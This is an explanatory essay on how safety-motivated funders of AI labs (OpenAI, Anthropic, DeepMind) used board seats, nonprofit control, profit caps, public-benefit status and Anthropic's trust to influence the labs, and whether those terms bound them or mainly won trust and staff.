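# Non-monetary terms in the safety-motivated funding of AI labs

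## What a funder can ask for besides a return

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that build advanced AI, took some of their early money from people who feared the technology. A *safety-motivated funder* is a donor or investor who funds a lab mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. A *commercial investor*, such as a venture fund, technology company or public shareholder, invests mainly for financial or strategic gain. Several of the labs' early deals came with *non-monetary terms*, which are conditions of the funding or features of the lab's structure that concern control, purpose or conduct rather than the size of the return. Examples include a seat on the board and a rule that puts a charity in charge of the company.

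Some people think these terms gave funders a real say over a dangerous technology while the labs were still small enough to need their money. Others think the founders wanted most of the terms anyway, that commercial investors would have accepted them, and that the terms mainly helped the labs attract staff and later capital. Judging between these views requires some company law, because the value of a promise about control depends largely on what someone can do if the company breaks it.

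### How a company is controlled

The companies behind OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law settles who controls them. (DeepMind was a British company, under law with the same broad outline.)

Shareholders own a company and elect a board of directors, normally once a year, to manage the business or supervise the people who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the company has chosen otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. According to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, courts will not second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly.

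A shareholder who thinks a product is dangerous cannot order the company to withhold it. Shareholders can instead vote to replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* usually allows a majority of the votes to remove a director without proof of misconduct. Someone with 51% of the votes can therefore fill the whole board, which may leave a shareholder with 49% unable to choose any directors.

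The *charter*, the company's founding document, can change nearly all of this. It can divide the shares into classes, give one class more votes than another or no votes at all, and reserve board seats for a particular class. Only that class can then remove its directors without cause. Amending the charter normally takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. If the amendment would harm the rights of one class, the Delaware Code gives that class a separate vote on it, even if its shares otherwise carry no vote. A right in the charter is therefore much harder to take away than the same right in a company policy, which the board can rewrite on its own.

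Anthropic's board shows how far a charter can separate votes from money. Before the company went public in November 2026, ordinary shareholders elected two of its seven directors, and holders of voting preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, had the right to elect the other four (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust kept its four seats after the IPO (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A general shareholder vote now fills the other three. A single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of that vote, while Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, cannot vote.

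### The devices

A *board seat* is the right to choose one director. The right can be attached to a class of shares in the company's charter or written into a contract with the company and its other shareholders. Either way, the holder can go to court if the company ignores it. A charter right lasts until the holders of those shares agree to give it up or the charter's conditions end it, and a contractual right ends with the contract. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a donor's seat there usually depends on the goodwill of the existing directors, who choose new directors. The director a funder chooses has one vote among several and owes loyalty to the organisation, not to the funder.

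An *observer seat* gives its holder the right to attend board meetings and read the board papers, but not to vote. The right normally comes from a contract, which sets out how the holder can enforce it and when it ends. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI for some months in 2023 and 2024.

Under *nonprofit control*, a charity's board appoints the directors of a profit-making company or otherwise governs it. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, explained in May 2025 why managing the company directly gives a charity much more power than appointing its directors, in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. OpenAI's nonprofit was then the legal manager of the business, so it could itself stop the release of an unsafe model. A nonprofit that only elects a company's directors has to hope that they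 will do so. State attorneys general, in OpenAI's case those of California and Delaware, can enforce a charity's duty to its mission. But the nonprofit's own board can bargain the control away unless the attorneys general prevent it.

A *profit cap* is a term in the agreement between a company and its investors that limits what an investor can receive to a multiple of the sum invested, with any excess going to a nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit has an interest in enforcing the cap because it collects the excess, and if it also controls the company, investors need its consent to raise the cap. OpenAI dropped its cap in 2025.

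A *purpose trust* holds property for a stated aim instead of for named people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, as an ordinary trust does. Delaware's statute, in the text on Counsel Stack, instead provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or the court appoints. A member of the public with only a general interest in the purpose cannot petition for one. Who can amend or dissolve the trust depends largely on the trust document, which need not be public. Anthropic's LTBT is a purpose trust, and its power comes from Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors but no claim on profits.

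*Non-voting shares* carry a financial stake but no vote, except where the law requires one. This term restricts the funder, who invests money but gives up influence. The company enforces it by not counting the holder's votes. The restriction can end when the shares are sold. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, the company's non-voting Class N shares generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

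*Shares with extra votes* usually keep founders in control after they have sold most of the company. Outsiders can rarely remove these shares, because the holders can defend them in court and in a class vote, but the charter may set a date or condition for ending them. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Anthropic founders' share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

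### Public benefit corporations

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's for-profit company has been a PBC since 2025.

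Few people can enforce this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the public purpose gives directors no duty to the people it is supposed to help, so a member of the public cannot sue them for neglecting it. Shareholders can sue if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, for a company on a stock exchange, 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's size, 2% of the company would cost roughly $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November 2026. The LTBT's single share, which has no economic rights, would not meet either threshold, so the trust's recourse is to replace directors.

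Shareholders also have little information to judge the company by. It must report to them on its public purpose only once every two years, against standards its own board picks, and it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Anyone who does get to court faces a test that favors the directors. Directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not do something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Whitmer wrote in May 2025, more than ten years after Delaware created the PBC, that no shareholder was known to have won a suit to enforce a PBC's public purpose, and the main development since then has not changed that. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, issued its first decision on the duties of PBC directors. The board of MPower Financing had approved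 a deal that would take two existing investors from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

Those shareholders mainly complained about money, arguing that the board had not properly looked for a better offer. The case is therefore little guide to how a court would treat an investor who accused a PBC of betraying its purpose. It is more useful for understanding how PBC status protects directors. When the board of an ordinary Delaware company sells control, it must seek the best price for shareholders. PBC directors must weigh the other interests too and, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) also reported, need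 not maximise the price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter to illustrate the difference. He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, Musk's offer was so high that their duties obliged them to sell.

Whitmer had worried that investors would sue PBC directors who put the mission first. That risk looks smaller after the July ruling, though the court ruled on only one financing.

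Dropping PBC status has become easier. Delaware once required the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve any change to the public purpose, as shown in the older text of the statute in LegalFix's *Section 363*. The current code has no such rule, so the ordinary procedure for amending a charter applies unless the company has adopted a stricter requirement. The PBC form alone therefore permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so.

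### The main cases

An entry in the last column means that the term accompanied the money. It does not mean that the funder asked for it.

| Date | Lab | Funder | Sum | Non-monetary term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | DeepMind (sale) | Google | Undisclosed; press reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million | Ethics and safety board; no military use |
| December 2015 | OpenAI (founding) | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and others | $1 billion pledged; roughly $130 million received | Nonprofit form; Musk and Altman as co-chairs |
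| March 2017 | OpenAI (grant) | Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker | $30 million over three years | Board seat |
| March to July 2019 | OpenAI (restructuring) | Khosla Ventures, Reid Hoffman's foundation, Microsoft | $1 billion from Microsoft; other sums undisclosed | Nonprofit control; profit cap, at 100 times for the first investors |
| May 2021 | Anthropic (Series A) | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz and others | $124 million | PBC form |
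| April 2022 | Anthropic (Series B) | Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX (lead) and others | $580 million | Non-voting shares for FTX |
| May 2023 | Anthropic (Series C) | Spark Capital (lead), Google and others | $450 million | Class T shares for the LTBT |

### When has money bought a term?

To say that a safety-motivated funder bought a term is to make several claims at once, and they can come apart:

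1. Did the money cause the term?
2. Would another investor have refused it?
3. Did it bind?

Whether safety-motivated money caused a lab to adopt a term depends on what would have happened if the money had not been offered. Founders who have already decided to form a PBC give nothing up when they promise a funder that they will. The useful evidence is who proposed what and when, though dates alone can mislead. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that the company created the Class T shares at the close of its Series C round, but a venture firm led that round, so the timing is no sign that a safety-motivated funder's money led to their creation.

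Whether commercial investors would refuse a term matters because a lab that could have had the same term and the same money from a venture fund did not need a safety-motivated funder to get it. Commercial investors accept more than one might expect. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. ABC News reported that shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it shifts power to the board. The software company Veeva Systems nonetheless adopted it in 2021, eight years after listing. But the terms investors accept from a company they badly want to own are weak evidence of what they would have accepted from a small lab with no product. Investors can also partly refuse a term by accepting it but paying less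 for the shares.

A *binding term* makes a lab act differently from how its managers or investors would otherwise choose, and they cannot easily remove it. A term can fail to meet either condition. A board seat may be secure but never change a vote, and a strong veto may come with an *override*, a rule that lets shareholders or others change or remove the safeguard without its guardians' consent. A term may be binding even if outsiders see no clashes, because managers may quietly drop a plan that they expect the board to block.

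Suppose a foundation offers an invented lab, Larkfield, $20 million on condition that it set up a committee to review every model before release. The founders had no such plan, and their emails show they agreed only to get the grant, so the money caused the term. But the committee can only advise, the chief executive picks its members, and the board can abolish it by simple majority. A venture fund that invests the following year doesn't object, because the committee costs it nothing. Eighteen months later, the committee asks for a three-month delay to test a model that has helped users write malware. Larkfield releases the model on schedule, and the board merges the committee into the marketing department at its next meeting.

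## The case that the money bought real influence over safety

Defenders of this kind of funding could agree that Larkfield's committee was worthless and argue that the foundation should have asked for a board seat. A lab's directors make the few decisions that matter enormously, such as whether to replace its chief executive, and a board seat costs little while the lab is small. A director who joined because of the dangers of AI can also raise questions that the other directors have little reason to raise. Even without a seat, a safety-motivated investor may take the place of one who doesn't care about safety.

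The claims about board seats rest mostly on one case, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The claim about displacing other investors comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Rare decisions and cheap seats

Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, and he took the seat on OpenAI's board. *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, which he published in June 2022, some months after giving up the seat, sets out what he thought a director was for. It draws on several boards without naming them. Directors of a charity typically meet every few months, know little about the organisation, and approve most of what the chief executive proposes. Karnofsky thought a good director might do this for years, and that what mattered was whether they would get the chief executive replaced when the mission required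 it and otherwise stay out of the way. He also wanted directors to watch for deals that would reduce the board's power, such as moving major assets into an affiliate that the board does not control.

OpenAI's board faced a similar decision in 2019, when it moved the lab's work into a new for-profit company. Karnofsky was a director at the time, so the grant at least gave a safety-motivated funder a vote on the company's design.

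On this view a seat is a kind of insurance, so how often the holder wins a vote is a poor measure of its value. The price of a seat also rises very quickly. Open Philanthropy paid $30 million in 2017, and in late November 2026 the same sum would have bought about 0.002% of Anthropic.

### What the 2017 grant was for

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) replied by proposing what became the grant, $10 million a year for three years as general support. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

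Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, far more contact than most directors have. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), close study of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. The published terms included no promise from OpenAI to spend a set share of its budget on safety or to hold back a dangerous model, so the money's influence over safety depended on what Karnofsky could achieve once he was there.

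When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out badly if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between the two organisations, though it expected that some might arise.

Open Philanthropy also gave reasons for making the grant so much larger than its others in the field. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading lab to funding any one line of research. The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, which is probably the best argument for the grant.

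The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman thought the price was high. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he pointed out that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. One commenter objected that OpenAI might have much less in the bank than the pledges suggested. The pledges did produce only about $130 million, so the grant was about a fifth of OpenAI's donations.

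But a sum large enough to matter to OpenAI was also large enough to help it build AI faster, which is another of Hoffman's objections.

### How the seat passed from Karnofsky to Toner

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership over time from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four: Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By the end of 2020, there were eight.

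Open Philanthropy had disclosed some close personal ties from the start. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy expected its existing relationships with OpenAI to help the two organisations communicate, and they probably did. These relationships also led to Karnofsky losing his board seat, because the Amodeis went on to found Anthropic with several colleagues.

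Before leaving, some of that group tried to get the board to push Altman out, the kind of decision that Karnofsky's essay describes as the board's most important job. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a New York Times report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers and failed. By Loeber's dates, Karnofsky was then a director. Because his partner was the scientist's sister, he would have been badly placed to take the researchers' side, whatever the merits.

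Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei was helping to start a competitor. Loeber found no press release or exact date for the departure. On 8 September, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, was joining the board. Toner had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy, so Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked his successor for a seat that appeared to be permanent. One of Loeber's readers replied that the seat deal had covered only three years and had long since expired. If so, Karnofsky could have suggested Toner, but the board was free to refuse.

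The reader's account fits better with how charities fill their boards, and Open Philanthropy announced no right to name a successor. Toner stayed on the board until late 2023 and, according to Hetzner (2024), took part in dismissing Altman that November. Toner (2023) said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow its work. If Karnofsky did choose Toner, her part in the dismissal was the grant's most dramatic consequence, and it came more than six years after Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

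### Did OpenAI need the money?

On a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, someone asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence. One answer came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and who later invested in Anthropic. He had gone back over messages from 2016 and debriefed with Karnofsky. He was well informed, but he also had a reason to defend the grant.

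Moskovitz wasn't sure how much anyone could legally share, and he warned that it is hard to show what any one director changes. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had urged OpenAI's other leaders to think more about them.

He was much firmer about the money. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%", though this concedes little, because OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant arrived. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its profit-making company sooner than 2019, or that the first donors would have given more. Another participant replied that critics were instead worried that OpenAI might have had less money without the grant, or had to accept it on worse terms, and that either could have slowed it down. The participant also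 asked why OpenAI had given up a board seat, which looked like a significant concession, if it could have raised the money by giving up less.

Moskovitz answered that giving a board seat wasn't a big concession, since young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers. He described Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?", and said that declining would have been fine. He thought OpenAI would have found roughly equivalent funding elsewhere, and hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had even slowed things down.

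A third participant suggested how $30 million could still have mattered. Suppose AI research is like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, and one ball in a hundred is the impressive result that brings in a huge investment. Thirty draws give a 26% chance of at least one such ball. For a lab that could pay for 300 draws anyway, another 30 raise the chance by only about one percentage point. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad, because if OpenAI had run short, it would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, and in theory it could still have drawn on the founders' pledges. But little of the pledged money arrived, which weakens his point about the pledges.

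If Moskovitz is right, the grant can't have sped up AI much, because OpenAI could easily have replaced it. But that also makes it harder for the grant's defenders to say that the money bought the seat. Altman was happy for Open Philanthropy to join and relaxed about a refusal, so OpenAI gave up little that it valued, and a smaller grant might also have secured the seat.

The grant's defenders can argue more narrowly that OpenAI was willing to give a board seat to a major backer, and that because Open Philanthropy became one, the seat went to someone who worried about AI. On this account the money determined who sat on the board, which was useful even if OpenAI made no sacrifice. Karnofsky defended the grant in a similar way in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said that much of the grant's purpose had been to take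 part in OpenAI's early decisions.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

Jaan Tallinn, who had been an early backer and board member of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, worth $124 million. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in April 2023, in an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. In a later podcast interview, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, he said that he also wanted a voice in these companies, and that his main constraint was not to accelerate them, so he was "always like a small investor".

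These aims conflict. A small investor can displace only a little of other investors' money, and the lead investor in a $124 million round is not obviously small. An investment also displaces other money only if someone else was ready to invest. Otherwise, it gives the lab more money. Tallinn believes that venture funds would have backed Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. If he is right, his money replaced theirs.

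Even then the effect wears off, because a growing lab soon needs more money than its safety-motivated backers can supply. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic within two years of Tallinn's round. Google and Amazon together now own 28% of the company, although neither has voting rights.

Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic when he invested. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded had just declined to sign it. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab, and noted that it had held back its chatbot Claude to deal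 with safety concerns.

Three years later Tallinn claimed even less influence. In late April 2026, in the Manifold interview *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, Hsu asked him whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its powerful Mythos model. Tallinn said not directly, and that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew. He had turned down a seat on its board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

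Tallinn welcomed the Mythos delay as a first serious sign that a lab could restrain itself. He also said that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it up by pausing to work on safety. But according to Tallinn, whose own money had helped start one of DeepMind's rivals, that plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others entered the race.

### What a seat might be worth

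A rough calculation shows what someone must believe to think a board seat is worth buying. The board's make-up below is real, but the other figures are invented.

At the end of 2020 OpenAI had eight directors, three of whom worked at the lab. A motion that those three were certain to oppose, such as dismissing one of them, would have needed five votes, and so the support of all five outside directors. If each of the other four outsiders has a 50% chance of supporting it, independently of the rest, the chance that the funder's director casts the deciding vote is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If there is also a one in three chance that such a motion comes up while the funder holds the seat, the chance that the seat ever decides a critical matter is about 2%.

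Suppose that the right decision would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit of the seat is 2% of that, or 0.02 percentage points. Suppose also that each month by which the grant hastens dangerous AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because people have less time to prepare. A speed-up of six days would then cancel the benefit. The table shows how likely a decisive vote has to be for the seat's benefit to equal the harm from the speed-up.

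| Speed-up from the grant | Chance of a decisive vote needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | Anything above zero |
| One day | 0.3% |
| Six days | 2% |
| One month | 10% |
| Six months | 60% |

The severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether the seat was worth having, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. The speed-up matters most, because estimates of it vary so widely. Reasonable people might disagree about the chance of a decisive vote by a factor of about five, but their estimates of the speed-up could range from zero, if they agree with Moskovitz, to several months, if they think the grant kept OpenAI going when it was short of money. Almost any seat is worth having if the grant caused no speed-up, but hardly any single seat would justify a speed-up of several months. The value of the seat therefore depends mainly on whether OpenAI could have replaced the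 money.

The calculation favors the seat by assuming that the funder's director always votes the right way. If one decisive vote in four is a mistake that does as much harm as a correct vote does good, the expected benefit halves, and a three-day speed-up is enough to cancel it. The calculation also leaves out what else $30 million could have paid for. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

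### One vote among many

The chance of a decisive vote is low in this example because the other directors can easily outvote one person. Karnofsky himself wrote that a majority of a charity's directors can do anything, including remove a director. OpenAI's directors didn't need to remove him, because he left the board over a conflict of interest.

Defenders can reply that most of what a director does happens outside votes. A director can question the chief executive, learn about plans early, and persuade colleagues before a vote. Karnofsky's weekly visits make the most sense as a way of doing this. A seat can also become more powerful over time. Three directors left OpenAI's board in the first seven months of 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements, so Toner became one of six directors instead of one of nine.

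There is little evidence either way on the point about persuasion. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI’s activities". Moskovitz's description of Karnofsky's work doesn't mention any such difference. Confidentiality may explain the omission, but outsiders still can't tell whether Karnofsky quietly changed minds as a director or had no effect.

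Relationships can also outlast a board seat. In September 2026, OpenAI brought back Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, appointed Christiano to its own board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. But Christiano was already a researcher at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant, so it is hard to give the grant much credit for his return.

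## The case that the terms mainly won trust, staff and later investment

Sceptics of the 2017 grant focus on what OpenAI gained from having Open Philanthropy on its board, while supporters point to what Open Philanthropy could do with the seat. A safety mission in a lab's structure reassures people whose help the lab needs, including researchers choosing an employer, donors, business customers, and officials deciding how strictly to regulate it. The lab benefits as soon as these people believe in the mission, and it can keep benefiting for years even if the mission never stops it from doing anything.

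If the terms greatly helped a lab win trust, staff and later investment, founders had good reason to adopt them without being asked, and commercial investors had little reason to object to terms that made the company more valuable. A lab that adopted terms for this benefit would do best with ones that sounded strict but almost never applied.

Lawyers and economists developed the theory behind this view to explain why so many hospitals and schools are nonprofits.

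### Why a selfish founder might start a nonprofit

A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot pay it to the people who control the organization. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this rule helps when buyers can't judge what they are getting, a problem he called *contract failure*. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, give the example of someone who needs a hospital in an emergency and has no time to compare prices or quality. Such a patient may prefer a nonprofit, because its managers have less to gain from cheating.

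Researchers who join an AI lab have a similar problem, because they can negotiate their salary but not how carefully the lab will test its models in five years.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a model in which even a completely selfish founder may choose a nonprofit. The founder picks the legal form, collects the customers' money, and only then decides how good the product will be, which no court can verify. Poor quality saves money but hurts the founder in other ways, such as a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. The owner of an ordinary company keeps the savings as cash, whereas the founder of a nonprofit can only spend them on perks such as better offices and longer holidays.

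Suppose the founder of a nonprofit values a dollar of perks at 50 cents, and cutting a corner would save $100. An ordinary owner cuts the corner if the harm to conscience and reputation feels like less than $100. The nonprofit's founder does so only if the harm feels like less than $50. Customers can work this out, so they will pay the nonprofit more.

More generally, let *b* be the non-financial loss, in dollars, from making the product slightly worse, and let *d* be what a dollar of perks is worth to the founder. The ordinary owner improves the product until the next improvement would cost *b*, and the nonprofit's founder continues until the next one would cost *b*/*d*. Because *d* is less than 1 and each improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit's product is better. In return for the higher price, the founder loses a fraction 1 − *d* of the value of everything the nonprofit earns.

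That loss grows with profits, so Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI fits the prediction well. It started as a nonprofit when it had nothing to sell, created a profit-making company in 2019, and dropped its profit cap in 2025. But its need for capital could also explain this sequence.

The model also requires that founders can't later convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company and keep the profits, because otherwise customers would have no reason to trust it.

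Glaeser and Shleifer suggest another reason for giving donors board seats. Donors don't want their money spent on perks, so their presence on the board reassures everyone else. Open Philanthropy's seat could have helped OpenAI in this way even if Karnofsky never changed a decision.

Anthropic fits the theory less well. A public benefit corporation can pay profits to its founders and investors without a cap, so the form doesn't reduce their incentive to seek more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest match, because its trustees gain nothing from higher profits.

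Hwang and Lund nevertheless open their essay with Anthropic, because they have a broader theory. They point out that contract failure can't be the whole explanation, since charitable foundations also control businesses whose products anyone can judge, such as the brewer Carlsberg. In their view, a purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere. It gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and gives people outside management a standard to enforce. They add that people believe in a purpose only when the company gives up profit for it. The clothing company Patagonia, for example, is expanding its repair and second-hand programmes even though it knows they will reduce sales of new clothes. A PBC that has never given up any profit has much less evidence that it is committed to its purpose.

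### What a shared mission saves in pay

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models workers who care about their employer's mission. A project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, *e*, and effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus, *p*, and satisfaction, *m*, which is larger when worker and employer share a mission. The worker chooses effort of *p* + *m*, so a dollar's worth of satisfaction produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus, and the employer doesn't have to pay for the satisfaction.

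With a fixed wage of *w*, the job is worth *w* + (*p* + *m*)²/2 to the worker. If a rival's offer is worth *u*, the employer has to match it, which gives a bonus of:

*p* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *m*

So a better offer elsewhere raises the bonus at the mission-driven employer too, but the discount of *m* stays the same. For AI labs, this means the discount becomes a smaller share of pay as salaries rise. A researcher who would give up $200,000 for the mission takes a 20% cut from a $1 million offer but only a 2% cut from a $10 million one.

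Besley and Ghatak also considered employers who might change the mission after hiring. Workers who expect the change won't accept lower pay, and those it surprises lose their motivation. A board of trustees that guards against this *mission drift* can therefore help with recruitment.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a lab employs 200 researchers who could each earn $1 million a year at a rival, but who accept 20% less because a trust can replace the lab's directors if the lab becomes reckless. The lab saves $40 million a year. If the founders own a quarter of the company, their share of the saving is $10 million a year. Whether real labs get any such discount is a separate question.

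Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the trust steps in, and that the company loses $500 million in profit if it does. The founders' share of that loss is $125 million. Suppose they would also pay $100 million to avoid losing control. Their total loss would be $225 million, so a 2% chance of it costs them an average of $4.5 million a year, which still leaves them $5.5 million a year ahead on average.

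The founders would break even if the chance were about 4.4% a year, or once in 23 years. Even founders who didn't care about safety would want the trust if they expected it to rarely do anything.

### When a term proves commitment

This is a problem for founders who do care about safety, because anyone can make the same calculation. If careless founders would also gain from setting up a trust, a trust is no evidence that a lab is careful.

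*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of when an action proves something about whoever takes it. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. If a degree takes less able people so much more effort that they don't think it worth getting, having one shows ability even if the course taught nothing useful, but a degree that everyone finds easy shows nothing. By the same reasoning, a term proves that a lab is committed to safety only if a lab that didn't care about safety would be unwilling to accept it.

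Careless founders would presumably clash with the trust more often, because they would try more dangerous things. Suppose the chance that the trust steps in each year is 10% for careless founders and 2% for careful ones. The table also shows what happens if the founders have an override that lets them escape the whole loss nine times out of ten.

| Per year | Careful founders | Careless founders |
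|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the saving on pay | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost of the trust, no override | $4.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Expected cost of the trust, with override | $0.45 million | $2.25 million |

Without the override, only careful founders gain from having the trust, so researchers can treat its existence as evidence that the founders are careful. The override lets careless founders gain too, so researchers can no longer infer anything about the founders from the trust's existence.

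The override saves the founders about $4 million a year, but if researchers understood it, they would have no reason to accept lower pay, and the founders would lose $10 million. Founders should therefore refuse an override unless they expect nobody to read the documents, in which case they can have the override and still pay researchers less.

An override can also have an innocent purpose, because someone has to be able to correct the trustees if they make a terrible mistake. Anthropic's LTBT has had an override from the start, although a large majority of shareholders must agree to use it.

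The nonprofit form may fail Spence's test too. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that managers who can't take profits home still benefit from bad work, because it takes less effort. It also argues that becoming a nonprofit costs an untrustworthy, inefficient provider less than it costs a good one. Likewise, an AI lab that expects never to make money gives up very little by promising to limit its profits. The promise is therefore weak evidence when a lab is young, which is also when safety-motivated funders have the most influence.

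A term that proves nothing can still attract people. Job applicants rarely read a company's charter, let alone a trust document. Someone who knows a lab only as the one with the safety trust may take the 20% pay cut whether or not there is an override. Real applicants are much easier to fool than the customers in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, who predict quality correctly.

In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified costly signals about AI in a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. Some signals have *sunk costs*, which the sender accepts at the start. Others *tie the sender's hands* with a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. *Instalment costs* fall due later, and *reducible costs* are incurred at the start but shrink if the sender behaves in certain ways.

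Forming a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a small sunk cost. A board seat or a trust creates instalment costs, which the lab incurs each time the director or trustees make it do something expensive. A power to override them lets the lab avoid further costs.

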